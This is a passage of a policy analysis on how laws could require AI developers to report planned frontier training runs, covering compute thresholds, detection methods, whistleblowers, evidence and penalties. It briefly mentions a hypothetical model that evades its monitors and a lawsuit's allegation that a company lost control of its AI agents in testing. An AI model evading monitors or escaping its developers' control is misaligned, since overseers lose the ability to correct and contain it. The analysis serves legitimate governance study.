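Model expansion raises a similar difficulty. A developer adds parameters to a trained model and trains it further, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. The equivalent cost of training from the beginning is:

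equivalent compute = compute used ÷ (1 − share saved)

For a project that uses 0.6 × 10^26 operations, the corrected total ranges from 0.75 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26. The reporting threshold of 10^26 lies inside that range, so the correction can't settle whether the developer must report. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from other researchers' experiments, which were not designed to measure savings in computation.

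A developer can also use less computation for training and more for inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. The model may work longer on a problem, or make many attempts and keep the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can often replace about 99% of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 training operations, but needs only 10^24 if the model does much more work per answer. With the same reduction, the example model would need 1.2 × 10^24 training operations, well below every threshold now in force.

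Adding inference compute to the threshold works badly for a planned model, because much of that compute will depend on how future customers use it. One may ask for a quick answer, while another may leave the model running for a week. A developer could forecast its own internal use, but far less certainly than its pretraining budget. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen and that separate rules must deal with use. Early notice will therefore miss some projects that produce dangerous abilities, because their training was too small to report.

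### Late, unrecorded and unexamined decisions

Tests based on intent or knowledge depend on when a company decides to train a model. Suppose the team starts preparing the example run in March but the board does not vote until 25 August. If only a board vote creates a plan, the July reporting date under the American proposal has already passed, and the next notice is due on 15 October, ten days after pretraining ends. A company could postpone the vote to delay the notice, but it could also be waiting for chips or a safety review.

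A minimum notice period removes the benefit of a late vote. Under a 60-day rule, a company that gave notice on 25 August could not start until 24 October, 53 days later than it had planned. Companies that changed their plans in good faith would face the same delay. An exemption for urgent runs would be hard to limit, because nearly every run is urgent in a competitive industry.

Another repair is to require notice after the first of several listed events, such as approval of a budget, a non-refundable reservation of chips for the project, or an instruction to prepare the full training data. A company can delay one of these fairly easily, but it is much harder to delay all of them without delaying the run, because a team cannot start a 35-day job on 100,000 chips with no budget, chips or data. The earliest event may happen while the project is still uncertain, so companies would file more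 notices about runs that never take place.

Companies may also make decisions without writing them down. An executive can tell the head of research in person that the run will go ahead, and the decision may not appear in the minutes until August. A law could require a developer to record its compute estimate, the date and the name of the person who approved it before starting any run above, say, 10^25 operations. This would add little work because the team needs most of the information anyway. The requirement cannot guarantee that the recorded date is correct, but it prevents a company from claiming that no estimate existed.

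The "reason to know" standard partly addresses deliberate ignorance. It is easy to apply to pretraining compute because anyone who knows the planned design can calculate the total. It is less useful for capability forecasts. A developer has its own reasons to predict pretraining loss, which Kaplan calls "an excellent research tool", and would risk wasting its training budget if it stopped. But it may honestly be unable to predict what a new kind of reinforcement learning will achieve. Treating it as if it had known would punish it for not making a forecast that the science doesn't support.

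### Self-serving judgement and defensive reporting

A materiality test leaves the developer to judge whether the facts would matter to a regulator, even when everyone agrees on when the board voted and how large the run will be. The people making that judgement want the project to succeed, and they may sincerely believe their safeguards make a risk unimportant. For example, a team that has reduced its security budget can persuade itself that the old budget was excessive.

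The law can narrow this judgement by listing facts that always count, such as a large increase in planned compute, weaker protection for the weights, or a plan to use the model to build its successor. A list is easy to follow but will eventually miss something, so the law also needs a general clause for other important facts. The developer would still judge which other facts are important, but could no longer leave out anything on the list.

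Cautious companies may respond to vague tests by reporting too much. If the law punishes a missing notice but not an unnecessary one, a company's lawyers will recommend filing whenever they are in doubt. Suppose 15 companies each consider four designs a year and train one. If they report every design, the agency receives 60 notices, including 45 for models that nobody trains.

Accepting one notice for each project, with the designs listed inside it, would be a better answer to excessive reporting than penalties, which would make companies hesitate when early notice is most useful. In the illustration, this would reduce the number of notices from 60 to 15. An expiry date, as in merger control, would clear out abandoned projects. This works if a project is easy to identify. A laboratory that tests ideas all year and moves people and chips between them could still define its projects to suit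 itself.

### Presumptions from chip orders and combined tests

A law could rely less on what companies say about their plans by presuming that a developer plans a reportable run if it reserves a large number of chips, such as enough to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. That would take about 32,000 chips at the speed and utilisation in the example. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the chips were for serving customers or for smaller experiments.

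The presumption would work best for a newcomer that rents 100,000 chips for the first time, because the reservation is unusual and the provider knows about it. For a company that already operates hundreds of thousands of chips, the presumption would always apply, so it wouldn't show when the next run begins. A regular statement of planned runs from such a company would be more informative than a presumption it has to rebut repeatedly.

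The efficient model is a harder case. If 2 × 10^25 operations are enough for a frontier model, a developer needs only about 6,400 chips for 90 days. Lowering the presumption's threshold to that level would cover many companies that rent chips for ordinary work, and each would have to explain what it uses them for.

Combining tests can help, but the result depends on whether a developer must meet all of them or just one. If a law covers only developers that meet both a compute test and a spending test, a company can escape by falling short on either. If meeting either test is enough, the law can still cover a developer whose efficient model falls below the compute threshold, or a rich laboratory whose cheap chips keep it below the spending threshold. The second version produces more reports about harmless projects, which is easier to accept if the law requires a brief notice than if it requires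 developers to commission an audit.

A rule could also combine a company test with a compute test. The company test would identify established developers, who would list their planned runs every quarter. A compute test that counted all authorised training could cover newcomers, who would have to give notice within a fixed number of days of approval, and always before the run. The efficient run and the optional second stage would then both appear on an established developer's list. A newcomer training the efficient version would be covered only if the compute threshold were 10^25 or lower.

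A small laboratory that improved an existing open model through post-training would still be hard to cover. It might have no earlier frontier model, no large chip order and a modest budget, and its own training could stay below 10^25 operations. A law could cover it by requiring every developer to report plans to improve a sufficiently capable model, but that would also cover thousands of companies and researchers who adapt open models for ordinary purposes.

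## Detecting, proving and punishing an unreported plan

Suppose a law requires a developer to report any planned run above 10^26 operations within two weeks of approving it. The board in the worked example approves its run on 1 March 2027, but the company files no notice by 15 March. To enforce the law, an agency has to learn that the plan exists, prove what the company decided and when, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. Most technical methods of detection work only once the chips are running, so the agency would depend mainly on documents and people until the run starts in September.

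### How an agency could find out

Existing compute thresholds depend on figures that companies report themselves. Ansari points out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the 2023 American order included an independent technical way to check those figures. The possible outside sources of evidence differ most in what they can reveal before a training run begins.

| Source | Before training starts | During training |
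|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips a company has bought | Little more |
| Cloud records | Reservations | Chip-hours used |
| Satellite images and power records | A large building and its power supply | A heavy, steady load |
| Whistleblowers | The plan, its size and its date | The run itself |
| Embedded evaluators | The plan, if their access covers it | Logs and interviews with staff |
| Technical verification on chips | Almost nothing | The amount of compute, once the technology is ready |

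*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well such methods would reveal hidden computing capacity. It cites work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million. That is enough for a hidden cluster as large as the one in the example, but sales records still help identify which companies could attempt a frontier run.

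Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites of that size need unusually large cooling equipment for such small buildings. One image-reading program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The example cluster would be easy to find unless its owner disguised it, though Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Training the efficient version of the model, at 2 × 10^25 operations, would take 58 days on 10,000 chips, which is about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find.

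With a well-known developer, telling a new training run from other work on the same chips is usually harder than finding the building that houses them. Ansari notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often monitoring electricity use would raise false alarms.

Cloud companies' billing records are more specific, listing the type of chip, the hours used and the network connections, and Ansari rates them as usable now. Software that reads such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A provider could also see a reservation months before a training run, but a developer that trains in its own data centre has no provider to report it.

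Verification on the chips themselves is further off. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Another method, proof of training, has the developer save copies of the model's weights at intervals. An inspector then repeats short stretches of training to check that each copy leads to the next. This would help establish how much compute a run used, but only after the run had used it. A mechanism that could act earlier would prevent a large run from starting until several parties had approved it cryptographically. No prototype exists, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative.

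Embedded evaluators could learn of the example run in March if they can read budgets and board papers. An evaluator who only tests models for dangerous abilities may have no reason to see either. A contract that treats future models as confidential could also prevent evaluators from disclosing an unreported plan they know about, unless the law overrode the contract for suspected breaches.

The FRONTIER Act bill partly addresses this for its government-licensed verifiers. Under the U.S. House text, a verifier may refer breaches of the verification rules to the Attorney General and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The duty to register is in a different section from those rules, so the bill does not expressly let a verifier refer a failure to register.

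### Employees who report a plan

An employee may be the best source before training because they can explain what a chip order is for. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against some employees. They can sue and recover their legal costs, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) adds that the only other relief is an injunction. A court could therefore order the company to stop retaliating but could not award damages under these provisions.

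SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who sees the budget for the example run, or an engineer who reserves its chips, may not qualify. The disclosure must also concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Since SB 53 does not require notice of a plan, an employee who only told the state that a run was coming might not be protected. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, so a duty to report plans would also protect more of the people who reveal them.

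The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees, and an employer that punishes someone after a report must show it had another reason. In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the industry and allow reinstatement and double back pay. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for reporting incidents but does not prohibit retaliation. Its ban on new state requirements covers disclosures "by a developer", so California's protections for employees would probably survive.

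None of these AI laws offers whistleblowers a reward. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. O'Melveny puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million for a single violation, so a similar scheme would pay at most $300,000. That may be too little to persuade a well-paid researcher to risk their career.

### Proving what the company planned

If an employee told the agency in June about the run due in September, the agency would demand the company's documents. It would have to prove the amount of compute, the company's state of mind and, if the law includes a materiality test, the importance of whatever the company left out.

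Before training, a design document that gives the number of parameters and tokens is the best evidence of compute, because anyone can apply the standard formula to it. After training, a cloud bill alone may not be enough. The bill for the example run would show 100,000 chips working for 35 days, which gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation but only 0.9 × 10^26 at 30%. A company could use the lower figure to claim that it never crossed the threshold. The agency could settle the question with training logs that record how many tokens the model processed.

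Investigators would look for evidence of intent and knowledge first in the board's minutes and the budget. If the minutes are vague, a chip contract with a September start date can help show what the board had decided. Messages can be more revealing. An email in which the head of research asks whether the run needs a notice would be strong evidence that the company knew how large the run would be. Witnesses can explain whether people treated the March vote as final. In the United States, a company cannot withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it, but individual executives can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. The company can usually withhold confidential legal advice, however, which may include the frankest discussion of whether a report was due.

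How much proof the agency needs depends on the penalty. In an American civil case, it generally has to show that its account is more likely true than not. A criminal case under the Defense Production Act would require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the company wilfully failed to report. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that acted negligently, so a company that never estimated its compute could still be liable.

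Getting documents can take longer than carrying out the plan. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If the example developer resisted a June demand until October, the agency would receive its proof after pretraining had ended. Officials also need people who can understand the documents. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

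Materiality is the hardest element to prove fairly. Suppose a forecast in March gave the model a 2% chance of learning to evade its monitors, the company left this out of its notice, and the model did evade them in December. Anyone who knows the outcome will tend to see the 2% as obviously important. The company would object that it could not have known. American securities courts take this objection seriously and refuse to recognise "fraud by hindsight", a phrase from a 1978 opinion by Judge Henry Friendly.

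The fairest evidence is what the company's staff wrote at the time. If the head of safety had called the 2% a reason to delay the run, the omission would be hard to defend whatever happened later. If experienced staff had read the forecast and seen nothing unusual, the December incident would add little to the case.

### Planning records and a named signatory

A duty to keep records would make these disputes easier to resolve. The FRONTIER Act bill would require developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. Developers would also have to keep any information they redacted for the same period. These rules cover audits and publications, so a developer could comply and still delete a superseded budget or compute estimate.

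Besides the dated compute estimate suggested earlier, a rule could also require companies to keep records of the approvals and chip reservations for every large run, including cancelled ones. A company accused of hiding a plan would probably say the plan was only tentative, and records of its past decisions would help test that claim. If nine of the last ten runs its board approved went ahead, the company would struggle to argue that approval meant little. Destroying the records would also be risky, because federal law already allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation.

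If developers had to list their planned runs every quarter, the law could also require a named officer to sign the list, even when it was empty. Prosecutors could then compare what the officer signed with what the officer had been told, instead of having to prove that the company knew it should have reported a run. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so Congress would not have to create a new penalty.

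A signed certification can still be false, as the altered merger documents in the KKR case suggest. An officer may also sign honestly after subordinates have hidden the plan from them. The law could deal with this by requiring the officer to ask the heads of research, finance and computing in writing before signing. The FRONTIER Act bill instead requires an outside verifier to certify that its own report is accurate and complete, but does not require any executive of the developer to certify the company's plans.

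### Fines and the cost of a run

| Law | Maximum sanction | Application to an unreported plan |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for a wilful failure | Only if the government first demands reports on plans |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covers late notice, if the developer counts as a provider |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | No duty to report a plan |
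| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers only | No duty to report a plan, but registration from 2027 |
| Illinois law | Civil penalties, for large developers only | No duty to report a plan, but registration from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act bill | $1 million per violation for each day, but $10,000 a day for failing to register | No duty to report a plan, but registration |

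Pretraining in the example would cost $167 million. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is 0.6% of that, and the Defense Production Act's maximum fine of $10,000 is 0.006%. But the Act also allows up to a year in prison, which may deter an executive far more than the fine deters the company.

The EU can impose much larger fines on established companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million, more than three times the cost of the run. For a newcomer with no sales, the maximum would be €15 million, roughly a tenth of the cost.

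When fines are charged daily, the total grows with the delay. A notice due on 15 March but filed on 1 September would be 170 days late. If a duty to report plans carried the FRONTIER Act bill's general rate of $1 million a day, the maximum fine would be $170 million, about the same as the cost of the run. At the bill's rate for failing to register, the maximum would be $1.7 million.

Whether a fine deters also depends on how likely the company is to be caught:

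expected fine = chance of detection × fine

If a developer values secrecy at $50 million and sees a 25% chance of detection, only a fine above $200 million would outweigh the benefit. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $250,000. Most developers would gain much less than $50 million by hiding a plan from an agency that keeps it confidential, so a modest fine may persuade them to file on time. Such a fine would do little to deter a developer that expects officials to stop its project or leak the details.

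Delay could be a stronger sanction than a fine for late paperwork. If the agency could hold up an unreported run for two weeks, the example developer would still have to pay for 100,000 chips that it couldn't use for the run. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million in total. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the chips to serve customers. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, disobeying an order to suspend development could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the breach was wilful. But such an order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which a missing notice would not establish.

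### Enforcement by December 2026

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under a frontier AI law by early December 2026. The closest public dispute under SB 53 began in February and concerned a finished model rather than a plan. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

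California has gone further under older laws. Its attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

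The California Attorney General brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law can be used to enforce other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. If that is right, OpenAI could not have reported the attack any earlier, even under a strict duty to report incidents. A planned run is different, because a company can hardly be unaware that it intends to use 100,000 chips.

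Florida had sued OpenAI in June over the marketing and risks of ChatGPT. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability. Both states could rely on general laws because they alleged deception and danger to the public. It would be hard to sue a developer on those grounds if it had only kept quiet about a planned run and had not yet harmed anyone, so a state would need a law that specifically requires developers to report their plans.

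### Objections to compelled reports

A company accused of hiding a plan could argue that the agency had no right to demand it. The Supreme Court applied a lenient test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which upheld an order requiring salt companies to file reports with the FTC. Under that test, an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The company could use the first condition to reopen the dispute over whether the Defense Production Act's survey power extends to AI safety. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret such statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A statute that expressly required reports of planned training would remove most of this argument.

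The First Amendment objection would remain, since it applies to both Congress and the states. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that courts usually apply a lenient test when the government requires businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants to limit that test to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Sokhansanj notes that this could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and many financial and health disclosures. He thinks xAI's claims will be hard to win, but the law is not fully settled.

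If courts accepted xAI's argument, a rule requiring developers to report planned models would be easier to challenge than one requiring them to disclose training data, because a developer with only a plan has nothing to advertise or sell yet. Keeping the reports confidential might not fully solve this problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The businesses had to give these reports only to the state, but the court objected to making them express opinions about harm.

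The best reply is for the law to ask mainly for facts. A start date and a compute estimate are like the figures companies already give tax and securities regulators, and reporting them does not require the developer to take a position on whether AI is dangerous. A requirement to write a new essay on the model's possible harms would be easier to challenge. If officials need a forecast, the law could ask for any that the company has already made for its own use. That would still compel disclosure, but it would not force the company to form an opinion.

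xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property by destroying trade secrets. It calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to Sokhansanj, such a claim depends partly on whether the company could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries without apparent difficulty, which hurts its case. A confidential report about a future run would be easier to defend on both points, because the developer would know about the duty when it made the plan and its rivals would not see the report.

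Theft of reported information remains a risk, as it was under the 2024 proposal. The FRONTIER Act bill would limit access to incident reports and internal-use summaries to officials who need them, and would exempt verifiers' reports from public records requests. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

An agency can reduce the damage from a theft by holding less information. Its file could contain the developer's name, the start date, the compute estimate and a contact, while the model's design and security plan stayed at the company for officials to read there. The bill already lets developers require auditors to review sensitive material on their premises. Reading the documents on site would take more staff time and make it harder to compare companies. However, a thief who stole the agency's files would learn when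 the next models were coming but not how each developer protects its weights.
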